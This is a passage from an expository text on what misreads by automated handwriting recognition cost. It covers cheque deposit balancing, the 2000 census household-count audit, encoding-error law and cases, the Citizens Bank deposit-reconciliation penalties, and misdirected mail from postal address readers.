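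The machine reads the cheques and the deposit slip, then compares the sum of the cheques with the slip's total before anyone looks at an image. If the two differ, a keyer sees the image with the lowest confidence score and types in the amount. The machine compares the totals again and shows the next image only if they still differ. An error in the slip's total could otherwise make the keyer retype every cheque amount, so the machine divides the slip's confidence score by the number of cheques. With 20 cheques, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.049, which puts the slip near the front of the queue.

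A deposit of 20 cheques has 21 amounts, including the one on the slip. If the machine misreads 1 percent of amounts independently, about 19 percent of such deposits will contain at least one error. If one amount is wrong and the confidence scores are useless, the keyer would type 11 amounts on average before the totals matched, at a cost of 55 cents. With good scores, one or two might be enough. The method can find even a misread with a high confidence score, though the keyer reaches it late.

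Balancing a deposit against its slip misses errors that cancel out. If the machine reads one cheque $50 too high and another $50 too low, the deposit still balances, but two people's accounts are wrong. This should be rare if errors are independent. It is more likely that the machine and the person paying in the cheque misread the same ambiguous digit. Both may read a badly written 1 as a 7, and the slip then matches the machine's wrong reading.

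The depositor may also have added up the cheques incorrectly. The keyer then types all 21 amounts, at a cost of $1.05, and the deposit still does not balance. The bank needs to find this mistake, but the machine's reading did not cause it. Elischer and colleagues noted that tracing a misread could cost far more than the transaction was worth, and that handling errors could take as much labour as machine reading saved.

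Later systems also checked one value against another, but obtained the second value in other ways. insideARM's *A2iA CheckReader Integrated into Leading Accounts Receivable Processing Software* describes payment software that balanced transactions in real time so that an operator could correct errors at once. At some cash machines, the customer types in details of the cheque. *TextMatcher* (2022) describes a neural network that compares the typed text directly with the image. The researchers tested it on about 50,000 images of cheque dates from the bank UniCredit. The typed entry is useful only if the customer has read the cheque correctly.

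### Expected values and soft edits

Many fields have no second copy on the document, but a system can still check whether the reading is a plausible value. This check catches fewer errors when more of the possible wrong values are plausible. In *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*, Wagstaff (2025) assembled 10,000 ZIP codes from images of single digits, using one writer's digits for each code. Her best neural network misread 2.99 percent of the codes. About half of the wrong answers were codes that did not exist, so a list of valid codes would have exposed them.

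If the wrong answers had been random five-digit numbers, the list of valid codes would have caught about 62 percent of them, because only 37,988 of the 100,000 possible codes are in use. This kind of check is nearly useless on cheques, because the only impossible amounts in Wagstaff's cheque test are those with an extra leading zero, such as $047.22.

The 2000 US census used *soft edits*, which set an expected range for most of the numbers people wrote in. According to Social Explorer, which reproduces the census documentation, if a reading's confidence score was too low or the number fell outside the range, a keyer looked at the image and typed in the answer. A soft edit did not itself change an unusual value, so a person who really was 103 could stay 103 in the record.

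Checking unusual values is efficient because misreads make up a large share of them. Suppose that 200 people in a million are over 100 years old, and the machine misreads another 1,000 people's ages as over 100. Five out of six readings above 100 are then wrong, even if the characters look clear, and a keyer handles only 1,200 images to correct 1,000 errors. But if the machine reads an age of 84 as 34, the result is plausible, and only a low confidence score could send it to a keyer.

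### The Data Capture Audit Resolution

The Census Bureau had a stronger check, the Data Capture Audit Resolution, for the number of people in a household. Rosenthal (2003) evaluated it for the Bureau in *DCS 2000 Data Capture Audit Resolution Process*. Each form asked how many people lived in the household and had a separate block of questions, called a *person panel*, for each of several people. Mail forms also had a list of names, called a *roster*.

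A program first decided which entries represented real people. It counted panels with enough data and roster entries with at least three legal characters, leaving out duplicates. It then compared the total with the stated household size. On forms filled in by enumerators, the census workers who visited households, it also used the number the enumerator recorded at the end of the interview. If the numbers conflicted, a clerk looked at the images.

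Clerks did two kinds of review. In a *Count Check*, the clerk could correct only the machine's reading of the household size. In a *Status Review*, the clerk could also decide whether an entry represented a person. The results below combine short and long forms.

| | Mail returns | Enumerator returns | All returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared | 80,307,212 | 46,559,547 | 126,866,759 |
| Failed | 1,644,605 (2.05%) | 1,027,517 (2.21%) | 2,672,122 (2.11%) |
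| Sent to Count Check | 618,261 | 264,294 | 882,555 |
| Met the test afterwards | 200,043 (32%) | 169,073 (64%) | 369,116 (42%) |
| Sent to Status Review | 1,026,344 | 763,223 | 1,789,567 |
| Met the test afterwards | 362,158 (35%) | Not known | Not known |

The check saved clerks a great deal of work. In 1990, they had gone through every mail return before filming and written down the largest possible number of people. In 2000, they looked at only the 2 percent of returns on which the numbers conflicted.

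One purpose of this checking was to keep stray marks from being counted as people. The mail returns in the Status Reviews contained about 3.2 million person panels that the program had counted as people. Clerks marked 270,726 of these as invalid, including 23,697 duplicates, and restored 61,478 panels that the program had left out.

About a third of the failed mail returns passed the test after the clerks had finished. The procedure did not require the others to pass, and many probably had problems, such as missing answers, that no clerk could solve from an image. According to Rosenthal, without the audit the Bureau would have had to add as many as 369,000 cases to its follow-up of households with conflicting or incomplete information.

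That estimate almost exactly equals the 369,116 returns that met the test after a Count Check, and probably came from that figure. If so, it leaves out the 362,158 mail returns that met the test after a Status Review. It also includes enumerator returns, although the census documentation mentions the telephone follow-up only for mail returns. The true saving could therefore be higher or lower.

The Bureau did not record the clerks' corrections to household-size readings, so nobody can count the misreads directly. But a Count Check could change only that reading. If the clerks followed their instructions, the machine must have misread the household size on the 369,116 returns that met the test after a Count Check. These made up 0.25 percent of mail returns and 0.36 percent of enumerator returns. Rosenthal concluded from the higher pass rate after Count Checks that the machine had much more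 trouble with enumerators' numbers than with the public's, but the difference is modest as a share of all returns.

Many failures had nothing to do with misreading. A respondent could write 4 as the number of people in the household and then describe only three. Of the 127,501 mail returns that reported a vacant home, 92 percent failed, and Rosenthal thought many of those homes might have been occupied. Of the mail returns from households of ten or more people, 39 percent failed, partly because the form had room for only 12 names.

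Passing the test also did little to show that the machine had read the rest of the form correctly. A roster entry counted as a person if it had three legal characters, even if the machine had misread all of them, and a wrong age did not change the count. About four million mail returns gave no household size, and 99.75 percent of them passed, presumably because the program had no stated number to compare with its count.

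In the most serious failure, the capture system did not pass on the changes the clerks made to person panels on enumerator returns, so the Bureau could not use them in the census records. The Bureau doesn't know how many such changes the clerks made, but 763,223 returns went to these reviews, 29 percent of all those that failed the test.

A comparison can show that something is wrong, but someone still has to look at the image, decide which value is right and correct the record. On the rejected Swiss cheques, always choosing the figures would have been wrong about half the time. One bank ignored flagged disagreements, so it paid for a second reading but got no protection from it.

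## Who bore the cost of a misread cheque

A bank can ignore disagreements between readings at little cost to itself when other people bear the loss. The $1 and $5 per misread in the earlier examples were the bank's costs, but the wrong amount itself usually came out of a customer's account.

### From the deposit to two accounts

Suppose the payee of the $86.40 cheque deposits it at one bank and the writer has an account at another. The payee's bank misreads the amount as $136.40, doesn't catch the error, and adds $136.40 to the payee's account. It then *encodes* the cheque, which traditionally meant printing the amount in magnetic ink along the bottom edge so that machines at later banks didn't have to read the handwriting. The writer's bank receives a demand for $136.40, pays it, and takes $136.40 from the writer's account.

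The payee now has $50 too much and the writer $50 too little, but neither bank is short. The payee's bank has received as much as it credited, and the writer's bank has taken from its customer what it paid out, so the banks' totals don't reveal the mistake. If the amount is read as too low instead, the payee has too little and the writer too much.

| Invented example | $86.40 read as $136.40 | $136.40 read as $86.40 |
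|---|---|---|
| Writer's account | $50 too low | $50 too high |
| Payee's account | $50 too high | $50 too low |
| Each bank's books | Balance | Balance |
| Customer with a reason to complain | Writer | Payee |

The payer and the payee can both notice the error as soon as the amount appears in their accounts, if they remember the correct amount or kept a record of it. But the one who gained has little reason to report it, and the one who lost may look only at the balance. A shop that deposits 30 cheques at once may see a single total on its statement and would have to add up the cheques again to find the mistake.

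Fees can make a small error much more expensive. Suppose the writer had $200 in the account and also wrote a cheque for $100. After both payments, the account should hold $13.60, but the misread leaves it overdrawn by $36.40, and the bank charges a fee of, say, $35. The writer loses $85, the $50 misread plus the fee, from an error that a keyer could have prevented for 5 cents. Under Chow's rule, a bank that counted this $85 as its own cost would need a threshold of 0.9994 for such a cheque, compared with 0.99 when a misread costs $5.

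### Rules for wrong amounts

US states base their cheque law on the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that each state adopts in its own version. If the two amounts on a cheque differ, the usual rule is that "words prevail over numbers" (Massachusetts Legislature, *Section 3-114*). Under an older New York wording, the figures count if the words are ambiguous (Public.Law, *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 3-118*).

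A machine that reads only the figures, as AT&T's did, can therefore take the wrong amount from a cheque without misreading anything. If the writer put $68.40 in figures and "eighty-six and 40/100" in words, the cheque is for $86.40. A machine that correctly reads the figures as $68.40 leaves the payee $18 short. A test that uses the figures as the correct answer counts this reading as a success, so its misread rate leaves out such errors.

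The Swiss system misread the legally decisive amount more often than the other amount. When a cheque's two amounts differ but a vision-language model returns them as equal, its output hides the conflict that the rule is meant to settle.

A misread doesn't change what the cheque's writer owes. According to the official comments in Justia's *Section 55-4-209* (2018), New Mexico's version of the encoding rule, encoding a wrong amount is not an "alteration" of the cheque. If someone writes a cheque for $2,500 and the payee's bank encodes $25,000, the writer's bank may take only $2,500 from the account. It can recover the other $22,500 from the payee's bank without first pursuing the person who received the money.

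If someone writes a cheque for $25,000 and the payee's bank encodes it as $2,500, the writer's bank is liable for the full $25,000. It may take the remaining $22,500 from the writer's account, so it loses money only if the account holds less than that.

Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 4-209*, anyone who encodes a cheque gives the later banks a *warranty*, a promise imposed by law, that the encoded information is correct. A bank that relied on the information in good faith can recover its loss, plus expenses and lost interest. The section makes no exception for careful encoders and doesn't distinguish between people and machines, so a bank can't escape the warranty by showing that its reading machine makes no more mistakes than a person.

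In the $50 example, the writer's bank should return $50 to the writer and can claim it from the payee's bank. The payee's bank can try to recover the money from the payee, but may be left with the loss if the payee has spent it and closed the account. The process starts only when someone notices the error. The warranty protects later banks, so the writer would normally have to complain to their own bank first.

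Section 4-406 of the Uniform Commercial Code requires customers to examine their statements reasonably promptly for unauthorised signatures and alterations. A wrongly encoded amount is not an alteration, so this duty does not seem to cover an ordinary misread. A bank's account agreement can still require customers to report other errors, and a delay can make the money harder to recover whatever the agreement requires.

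Under the Code, a customer can also claim against a bank that wrongly refuses a cheque. If the misread in the example had led the writer's bank to refuse the $100 cheque, the writer could probably have claimed the resulting losses, but would have had to prove them.

### Two encoding errors in court

In *Troy Bank and Trust Company v. The Citizens Bank*, reproduced on FindLaw, a company deposited a $100,000 cheque at The Citizens Bank on 16 December 2009. The Citizens Bank, which is not the bank in the 2015 orders described below, encoded the cheque as $1,000. The cheque writer's account at Troy Bank held $199,083.39, enough for the full amount, but Troy Bank took only $1,000 from it.

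The Citizens Bank discovered the mistake on 22 January and requested the other $99,000 through the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which also clears cheques. Troy Bank paid. The banks could at first have corrected the error from the writer's own money, but five weeks later the account no longer held enough. Troy Bank demanded $98,436.43 from The Citizens Bank. The amount suggests that Troy Bank had been able to recover only about $564 from the account.

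The trial court ruled for The Citizens Bank, partly because Troy Bank could have refused the second payment. Alabama's Supreme Court reversed the judgment and sent the case back. It held that Troy Bank had already become liable for the whole $100,000 when it paid the cheque at the wrong amount and didn't return it in time. The Federal Reserve's procedure for claiming such losses has a limit of 20 banking days, but the court held that Troy Bank could rely on the encoding warranty instead.

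The judges found no earlier case in any US state that applied this section of the Code. Banks probably settle most encoding errors through the Federal Reserve's procedures, without going to court.

*Encoding Error Proves Costly* (Burnett, 2005) describes another case, in which the customer received too little and had to sue. In April 2000, the wholesaler Douglas Companies deposited a cheque for $240,000 at Commercial National Bank of Texarkana. The bank encoded it as $24,000, leaving Douglas $216,000 short. The statement arrived within days, but one controller had left and the next fell ill, so nobody at Douglas noticed the error until November.

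Commercial National credited Douglas the next day, but the Federal Reserve rejected the bank's request for the missing money because it was more than six months old. The bank then sent a request directly to Wells Fargo, the cheque writer's bank, but used the wrong address. When the request reached the right office on 14 November, the writer's account still held enough money, but it closed the next day. A Wells Fargo employee searched the wrong database and found no record of the cheque, and Commercial National eventually took the $216,000 back from Douglas.

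Douglas sued for negligence and breach of contract and won. Commercial National pointed to its account agreement, which gave customers 60 days to report errors, but the courts held that the clause covered only money leaving an account. Burnett thinks the bank might have won and left Douglas with the loss if the agreement had also covered deposits.

The bank also argued that a jury should not decide whether it had been negligent, because federal rules already covered encoding errors. The appeals court disagreed and compared encoding errors to car accidents, which are also common. A bank that knows its machine misreads about 1 percent of cheques could expect a similar answer if it argued that some errors are inevitable. The published accounts of these two cases do not establish whether a person or a machine entered the wrong amount.

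### The differences that Citizens Bank ignored

Each lawsuit was about a single error large enough to justify going to court. The 2015 orders against Citizens Bank, which operated in the US Northeast and Midwest, concerned small errors that would rarely have been worth a lawsuit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that enforces consumer law at large banks, investigated after a tip from a whistle-blower.

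The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2015) covers two banks in the same group, Citizens Bank and Citizens Bank of Pennsylvania, from January 2008 to November 2013. The banks accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

A customer handed in cheques or cash with a deposit slip and received a receipt for the total written on the slip. Branches sent the documents to processing centres, where the banks' Enterprise Transaction System compared the total read from the slip with the sum of the items deposited. When the two differed, the system flagged the deposit.

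The cross-check worked, but staff normally looked at the documents only if the difference was above a cut-off, which was $50 until September 2012 and $25 after that. For smaller differences, the banks credited the amount read from the slip, even when they knew the items added up to a different amount. In most cases, the amount read from the slip was wrong. Crediting the sum of the items instead would probably have produced fewer errors without extra labour.

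The system would not accept a deposit that didn't balance, so the banks created "substitution tickets", which moved the difference to or from their own ledger. Suppose a customer deposited cheques for $140 and the bank read the deposit slip as $100. The bank collected $140 from the cheque writers' banks, credited the customer with $100 and put the other $40 in its ledger. The bank therefore gained the money the customer lost, which in an ordinary misread goes to another customer. If the bank read the slip as $180, the customer received $40 too much at the bank's expense.

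According to the CFPB, the practice left consumers about $12.3 million short. It also broke the banks' own policy, which required a limited review of middle-sized differences, most recently those between $5 and $25, because staff didn't do this review in most cases. Cullen and Dykman's *OCC Issues Consent Order against Citizens Bank for Deposit Reconciliation Practices* (2015), a law firm's summary of a parallel order, reports that employees often used the slip amount regardless of the size of the difference. This conflicts with the CFPB's finding that the banks' practice was to investigate differences above the cut-off.

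It is impossible to tell how much of the $12.3 million came from machine misreads. The CFPB's press release lists three causes: the scanner misread the slip, the scanner misread a cheque, or the customer wrote a total that didn't match the cheques. The order names the transaction system but not the engine that read the handwriting, so the case can't be counted as a neural-network failure. The case does show what happened to errors, whatever their cause, after the system detected them.

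The cause of an error also affected the customer's chance of noticing it. If the scanner misread a correct slip, the statement and the receipt showed different amounts, which a careful customer could notice. If the customer had added up the cheques wrongly, the slip, receipt and statement all showed the same wrong total, so only the bank had a warning that something was wrong, and it didn't tell the customer.

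A misread cheque could also make the person who wrote it lose money. Suppose the deposit slip correctly stated $86.40, but the bank read the cheque as $136.40 and collected that amount. If the bank credited the slip total, the depositor received the right sum, but the cheque's writer paid $50 too much, and the extra money stayed on the bank's books. The order required refunds only to depositors who had received too little. A writer with an account elsewhere would have had to find the error and complain to their own bank.

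### Findings, refunds and penalties

The CFPB found the practice unfair because it caused substantial harm that customers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by any benefit to customers or competition. It also found the practice deceptive because the account agreement described deposits as "subject to verification", which implied that the banks would make sure customers received the right amount.

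Two other regulators issued their own orders on the same day, under a different law against unfair and deceptive practices. They were the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and also supervises some banks.

| Regulator | Institutions covered | Penalty | Refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
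| CFPB | Both banks and their parent company | $7.5 million | About $11 million to consumers |
| OCC (2015) | Citizens Bank | $10 million | Full repayment of customers who received too little |
| FDIC (2015) | Citizens Bank of Pennsylvania | $3 million | About $5.8 million to consumers and businesses |

The penalties add up to $20.5 million. The refunds overlap, because a payment to a consumer under the OCC's order also satisfied the same obligation under the CFPB's. The Los Angeles Times' *Citizens Bank to pay $34.5 million for shortchanging customers* (2015) gives the combined refunds as at least $14 million, with $11 million for consumers and $3 million for businesses.

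The refunds had to include interest and any fees that reasonably resulted from the missing money, such as the overdraft, insufficient-funds and monthly maintenance fees listed in the CFPB's order. A small shortfall can trigger these fees by pushing an account below zero or below a minimum balance. The order does not include a figure for how much of the $11 million was for fees.

Customers didn't have to file a claim. The bank had to credit open accounts and send cheques to people who had closed theirs, with a letter explaining the calculation. An independent consultant had to check a sample of the refunds. This arrangement was necessary because many customers could not have known they had lost anything.

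The individual losses were small. The FDIC's $5.8 million covered more than 475,000 accounts, an average of about $12 each. Few people would sue over $12, even if they noticed it was missing, which probably helps explain how the practice lasted almost six years.

The OCC ended its order in August 2017 (*Order Terminating the Consent Order*, 2017). The CFPB has also ended its order (*RBS Citizens Financial Group, Inc*, CFPB web page).

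### What the cut-off saved and who paid for it

Every bank has to decide which errors are worth investigating, and a cut-off is a reasonable way to do so if the bank counts all the costs. Suppose a clerk paid $18 an hour needs two minutes to review the images of a deposit that doesn't balance. The review costs 60 cents, so it is worth doing only when the bank would otherwise expect to lose more than that.

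Citizens Bank told the Los Angeles Times that the amounts customers had lost and gained were "approximately equal". If so, the bank's average loss from ignoring small differences was close to zero, and it benefited mainly by saving the labour of investigating them.

As long as nobody complained, ignoring a $40 difference then cost the bank about the same as ignoring a $4 one. The cut-off mainly protected the bank from errors large enough for customers to notice, or for an overpayment to matter. A customer who was $40 short had no balancing entry to make up the loss. *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Richard Cordray* anticipates the argument that "it all came out in the wash" and replies that gains for some customers did not undo the harm to others.

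The errors did not cancel out for individual customers, because different people gained and lost. They can average out over a bank's millions of deposits, but a customer who makes two deposits a month may have only one error in several years. The errors didn't cancel out in the final settlement either. Customers who had received too much were allowed to keep it, so the bank paid for errors in both directions.

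The bank would have borne the cost of ignoring a difference if it had credited the higher of the two amounts whenever it chose not to investigate. If the higher amount was wrong half the time, ignoring a $40 difference would have cost the bank $20 on average. At 60 cents a review, investigating would have been cheaper than ignoring any difference above $1.20, far below the actual cut-offs of $50 and $25.

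Reviewing all the small differences would probably have cost less than the $20.5 million in penalties. If customers lost an average of $10 on each affected deposit, the $12.3 million came from 1.23 million deposits. Adding an equal number of deposits with errors in the customers' favour gives about 2.5 million, which would cost about $1.5 million to review at 60 cents each. If the average loss was $2, the review would cost about $7.4 million. Both estimates leave out business accounts and assume that one quick look would settle each case.

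However, the bank could not be sure it would be penalised when it set the cut-off. The CFPB had never before taken action over deposit processing, and it learned of the practice from a whistle-blower. A bank that considered only its likely costs could easily have concluded that the reviews were a waste of money.

### After the Citizens Bank orders

Tom Feltner of the Consumer Federation of America told the Los Angeles Times that the problem didn't appear to be widespread in the industry. The Federal Reserve, CFPB, FDIC, NCUA and OCC soon published evidence that Citizens was not the only institution involved. Their *Interagency Guidance Regarding Deposit Reconciliation Practices* (2016) reports that some institutions did not investigate or correct every deposit discrepancy, so some customers received less than they had deposited. It does not give the number of institutions or customers affected.

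The guidance lists wrong deposit slips, encoding errors and poor images among the causes of deposit discrepancies. It expects banks to avoid discrepancies, reconcile them or settle them in a way that does not disadvantage customers. This wording seems to allow a bank to credit the higher amount when an investigation would cost more than the difference, but it does not allow a bank to keep the difference just because it is small.

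The agencies also warned that an uncorrected difference could break the rules on how soon customers must have access to their money. A bank can avoid civil liability under those rules if it proves that the error was unintentional and that it had reasonable procedures to prevent such errors. An isolated misread might meet this test, but a policy of ignoring flagged differences is much less likely to, because the bank knows about each one and chooses not to correct it.

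When depositing a cheque by phone, the customer photographs it and typically types in the amount, which the bank can compare with a machine reading of the image. At a cash machine, the customer may see the machine's reading and confirm or correct it. Either method lets the payee catch an error before the money is transferred, but the person who wrote the cheque, who loses money if the amount is too high, is not there to check it.

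A bank cannot escape its responsibility to other banks by having the customer enter the amount. Under Section 4-209, as the Massachusetts Legislature published it in February 2026, if a customer encodes a cheque, the customer's bank also warrants that the encoding is correct. If typing an amount into a phone counts as encoding, the bank that took the deposit is still liable to the cheque writer's bank. If it doesn't, the bank that later encodes the amount makes the warranty itself.

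Whether the bank or its customer bears the loss depends largely on the account agreement and on how the bank handles a difference between the typed amount and the machine's reading. If a payee types $86.40 for a cheque that the machine reads as $136.40, the bank can look at the image before it credits either amount. Automatically accepting the payee's entry can leave the payee $50 short if the payee mistyped, while automatically accepting the machine's reading can take an extra $50 from the cheque's writer if the machine misread.

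## What a misread address cost the post

When a bank misreads a cheque, the wrong amount can stay in two accounts unnoticed. A misread address is easier to spot because the envelope still shows the right one. But once the envelope has a barcode, the sorting machines read only that, so the letter may travel a long way before a person looks at the address again.

### How a handwritten address became a barcode

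The Remote Computer Reader handled only addresses that an optical character reader had failed to read, for example because they were handwritten or badly printed. It worked from an image of the envelope, and if it failed too, the image went to a keyer. GAO's *U.S. Postal Service* (1998), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, describes this sequence.

Tanton of Lockheed Martin explains in Mailing Systems Technology that at first, the sorter sprayed a fluorescent code on each unread letter, and workers put these letters in trays. About 30 minutes later, the letters went through a second sort, in which the machine used the code to look up the address that the computer had found in the meantime. Later versions found the address in less than two-tenths of a second, while the letter was still in the machine.

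The delivery barcode could have 5, 9 or 11 digits. A longer barcode left less sorting for people to do, but it had more digits that could be wrong.

| Part of the barcode | What it identifies | Effect if only this part is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First five digits | The post office that delivers the letter | The letter goes to another post office, perhaps in another city |
| Next four digits | A carrier route, building, large firm or post office box | The letter reaches the right post office but may go to the wrong carrier |
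| Last two digits | The end of the street number | The letter is in the wrong place in the carrier's bundle |

Before it could read an address, the machine had to find it on the envelope. June Eva Peoples, the RAF vice president who made the $90 million savings claim, told Saldarini that sloppy handwriting was not necessarily the main difficulty. People write all over the envelope, and few print the address neatly in the recommended format.

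Once the machine had read the ZIP code and street number, comparing the street name with the directory also helped check those readings. If the machine misread 80537 as 80532 on Turk's test letter, the comparison would reveal the mistake unless 80532 had a house with the same number on a street whose name resembled Saddle Notch Drive.

The directory was less useful when the writer left out part of the address. Srihari and Setlur describe a letter to John Doe at 123 Main St. in a town that has both a 123 Main St. N and a 123 Main St. S. The directory listed addresses but no personal names, so it could not show which address was his. The Postal Service planned to test a commercial database that might show that John Doe lived at 123 Main St. S. This would reduce rejects, but it could also cause a new kind of error if he had moved since the database was updated.

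When only part of an address is certain, a shorter barcode is a sensible compromise. A correct five-digit code takes the letter to the right post office, where someone can sort it by hand. Guessing the other six digits could save that work, but it could also send the letter to the wrong carrier.

It is still unclear which of these steps used neural networks. A network would most naturally have read the ZIP code and street number, since Bell Labs had trained its 1989 network on digits from envelopes. But a Postal Service manager told Mayer that the recent improvements came from the University at Buffalo, Lockheed Martin and Parascript. Parascript's cheque reader matched digits with stored prototypes, and its postal software may have done the same. A wrong barcode is therefore best treated as an error of the whole system, including the directory.

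### What happened to a letter with the wrong barcode

If the machine had accepted 80532 for Turk's letter and found a plausible address there, two sorters would have used the barcode for that address without rereading the handwriting. The first would have put the letter with the mail for the wrong post office. The second would have placed it among one carrier's letters, in the order of the houses on the route.

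Before 1993, the carrier would probably have caught the error in the office, because carriers sorted their letters by hand each morning. That year the Postal Service began giving carriers letters already sorted by machine. According to GAO, city carriers had to take these letters to the street without sorting or inspecting them, since the savings depended on skipping that step. They found undeliverable letters only on their rounds and brought them back to the office at the end of the day. Many carriers complained that this harmed service, but postal officials denied it.

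Back at the office, a clerk had to read the address and send the letter on. If the clerk returned it to the automated mail without covering the barcode, the sorters would send it to the same wrong address again. So the letter would be delayed by at least a day, plus the time it took to travel from the wrong post office to the right one.

An error in the last two digits usually did less damage. The carrier might notice that the letter was out of order and still deliver it that day. But a carrier who did not notice might leave it at a neighbour's house, and then it would arrive only if the neighbour passed it on.

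Postal Service workers in each delivery office checked the machine-ordered letters until 98 percent were in the right place on three consecutive days. After that, the letters went straight to the street. A city route received about 1,000 such letters a day in 1997, so an office that only just passed could send each carrier out with about 20 misplaced letters. Some of these were misreads, while others had damaged or outdated barcodes or had been dropped in the wrong place by the sorter. GAO found that the Postal Service lacked the data to measure sorting accuracy nationally and so could not know how many offices stayed above 98 percent.

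Sorting errors also made carriers distrust the correctly sorted letters. In the first years, many carriers wanted to re-sort the machine-ordered letters by hand, partly because they doubted the machines' accuracy, and their managers let them. At the standard rates for sorting and bundling, 1,000 letters take about 70 minutes. If 20 of them are out of place, the carrier spends three and a half minutes for each error found, and re-sorting cancels most of the saving expected from the machines.

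### The price of a reject and the price of a misread

A keyer had about 3.5 seconds for each rejected image and got through around 900 images an hour, with about 7,150 keystrokes, according to a Salt Lake City keying centre worker's account published by USPS. That is only about eight keystrokes per image, too few for a full address, so the computer must still have completed the address from the directory. Keyers working at this speed presumably made mistakes too, and a mistake that matched another real address would produce the same kind of wrong barcode as a misread.

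GAO's *Postal Service* compares the cost of keying by contractors and by postal employees, assuming 23 billion letters a year. In one scenario, in which temporary employees received benefits similar to those of permanent staff, GAO estimated that postal employees would cost 28 percent, or about $174 million a year, more than contractors. If that estimate covers the same 23 billion letters, contractors would have cost about $620 million, or 2.7 cents a letter, and postal employees about 3.5 cents. Keying a rejected letter therefore cost roughly 3 cents in the mid-1990s.

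A letter cost more if it had to be sorted by hand. A USPS press release, apparently from about 2001, puts the cost of sorting 1,000 letters at more than $55 by hand and about $5 by machine, or more than 5.5 cents and about half a cent per letter. Keying in an address was worthwhile because the letter could then be sorted by machine.

The cost of a misread depends on how far the letter travels. Suppose people sort it by hand at both the wrong post office and the right one, and a machine sorts it one more time. The extra sorting costs about 12 cents, as much as four keyings. By Chow's rule, the Postal Service should then accept any answer that is more than 75 percent likely to be right, a much lower threshold than either bank in the earlier examples needed.

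But the 12 cents leaves out transport, the carrier's time and any harm to the person waiting for the letter or to the Postal Service's reputation. The very low error limit that Lawson and colleagues wanted makes sense only if these costs were several times the cost of sorting, or if each letter was handled many more times than in the example.

### Official figures for misdirected mail

The best official figures come from the USPS Office of Inspector General's *Misrouted Mail Within the U.S. Postal Service Network* (2021), an audit of March to September 2020. In those seven months, the Postal Service recorded 72.5 million First-Class letters that arrived at the wrong facility. That was about 340,000 a day, or 0.15 percent of the 47.9 billion First-Class letters it processed.

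The auditors estimated that rehandling misrouted letters and packages had cost almost $110 million. The published version does not split this sum between the two, and it blacks out the number of packages. If letters accounted for all of it, the average would be about $1.50 per misrouted letter, so the true figure must be lower. At $1.50, a misread would cost as much as 50 keyings at the mid-1990s price, which would raise the threshold to 0.98.

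Postal managers rejected the $110 million figure. They argued that the data included mail they had deliberately sent to another plant because the usual one was too busy, and that only a small part of the recorded mail had been misrouted. The auditors replied that the average distance between the expected and actual facilities was too long for such transfers. Neither side could prove its case because the tracking systems could not distinguish the two kinds of mail. The systems also sometimes assigned errors to the wrong plant. When Milwaukee misrouted packages it had received from Madison, Wisconsin, the records showed the error as Madison's.

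The auditors found old routing labels on trays and sacks, packages that bounced off overfull chutes into the wrong bin, and sorting machines whose belts needed adjustment. A tray with an old label can send hundreds of correctly barcoded letters to the wrong city at once. The audit does not list misread addresses among the causes, but the auditors could have missed even common misreads, because they watched how employees and machines handled the mail without comparing barcodes with addresses.

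The 0.15 percent figure cannot settle the question either. Suppose one First-Class letter in 50 had a handwritten address and the reader got the ZIP code wrong on 1 percent of those. These errors would add 0.02 percentage points, or about an eighth of all misrouted letters, and could not be identified from the total. The figure also leaves out letters that reached the right post office but went to the wrong carrier or house.

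The audit gives no average delay, but it reports that postal managers had named misrouted mail as the leading cause of missed delivery standards. In a separate report, the USPS Office of Inspector General recommended that the Postal Service find the root causes of missorted and missent mail at plants with a lot of it. The Postal Service agreed, but the recommendation was still listed as open.

### How the read rate rose

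Most of the rise in the read rate for handwritten addresses came in 1997 and 1998.

| Date | Handwritten addresses read | Printed addresses read | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 2% | 35% | Mailing Systems Technology, Tech Monitor |
| 1997, earlier software | 2% | – | Mayer |
| 1997, after the national rollout | 23% | – | Mailing Systems Technology |
| 1998 | 52% | – | Mailing Systems Technology |
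| 1999 | 53% | – | Mayer |
| Undated, probably shortly before 2005 | 86% | 93% | Tech Monitor |
| About 2005 | 89% | 94% | Mailing Systems Technology |

The two figures for 1997 are compatible if the first describes the machines before they received the new handwriting software. This is a guess, because Mayer does not give the month. The date of the 86 percent figure is also an estimate. Tech Monitor counts about 350 sites with the reader and Tanton about 375, which suggests that the Tech Monitor figure is slightly older.

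In 1999 the Postal Service wanted its machines to read 80 percent of handwritten addresses by 2001. They probably missed that date, since Tanton describes 80 percent as the target for 2004. They did exceed the 2004 target.

All these numbers come from the Postal Service or its suppliers. Tech Monitor describes the 86 percent as "accurately" read but gives no separate error rate, so the word adds little.

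In a laboratory test, AddressScript, Parascript's program for handwritten addresses, read 64 percent of 50,000 images, or 32,000 envelopes, while keeping its errors within the Postal Service's limit. A limit of 1 percent of accepted addresses would have allowed 320 wrong barcodes, and a limit of 3 percent would have allowed 960. Without the value of the limit, the result shows how much keying the program could save, but not how many letters it would misdirect.

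### Paying suppliers for reads and for fewer errors

The Postal Service's suppliers shared the risk that the software would not improve. Tanton explains that Lockheed Martin and Parascript offered better handwriting recognition in return for a share of the money the Postal Service saved. If the software had not read more addresses, there would have been no savings to share. The read rate in 1998 was 52 percent, slightly above the 50 percent the partners had expected.

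The 1999 contract continued this approach. It covered upgrades to 255 readers and was worth up to $153.8 million, or about $600,000 per reader. According to Mayer, it included incentives for handwritten read rates above 75 percent and for lower error rates.

The second incentive was necessary because a supplier can raise the read rate just by lowering the threshold, and a contract that paid only for reads would reward this even when the Postal Service lost money. Suppose a machine reads 750 of 1,000 handwritten addresses, and a lower threshold adds another 50, of which ten are wrong. The read rate rises from 75 to 80 percent, although the software is no better. The Postal Service saves about $1.50 by not having to key those 50 addresses, but it misdirects ten more letters. If each misdirected letter costs 12 cents, the Postal Service is still 30 cents better off, but if each costs $1.50,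 it loses $13.50.

An incentive for fewer errors works only if someone measures the errors, and measuring them costs much more than counting reads. Mayer does not report what error rate the contract required or how much of the payment depended on errors. If that share was small, the supplier still had good reason to concentrate on the number of reads.

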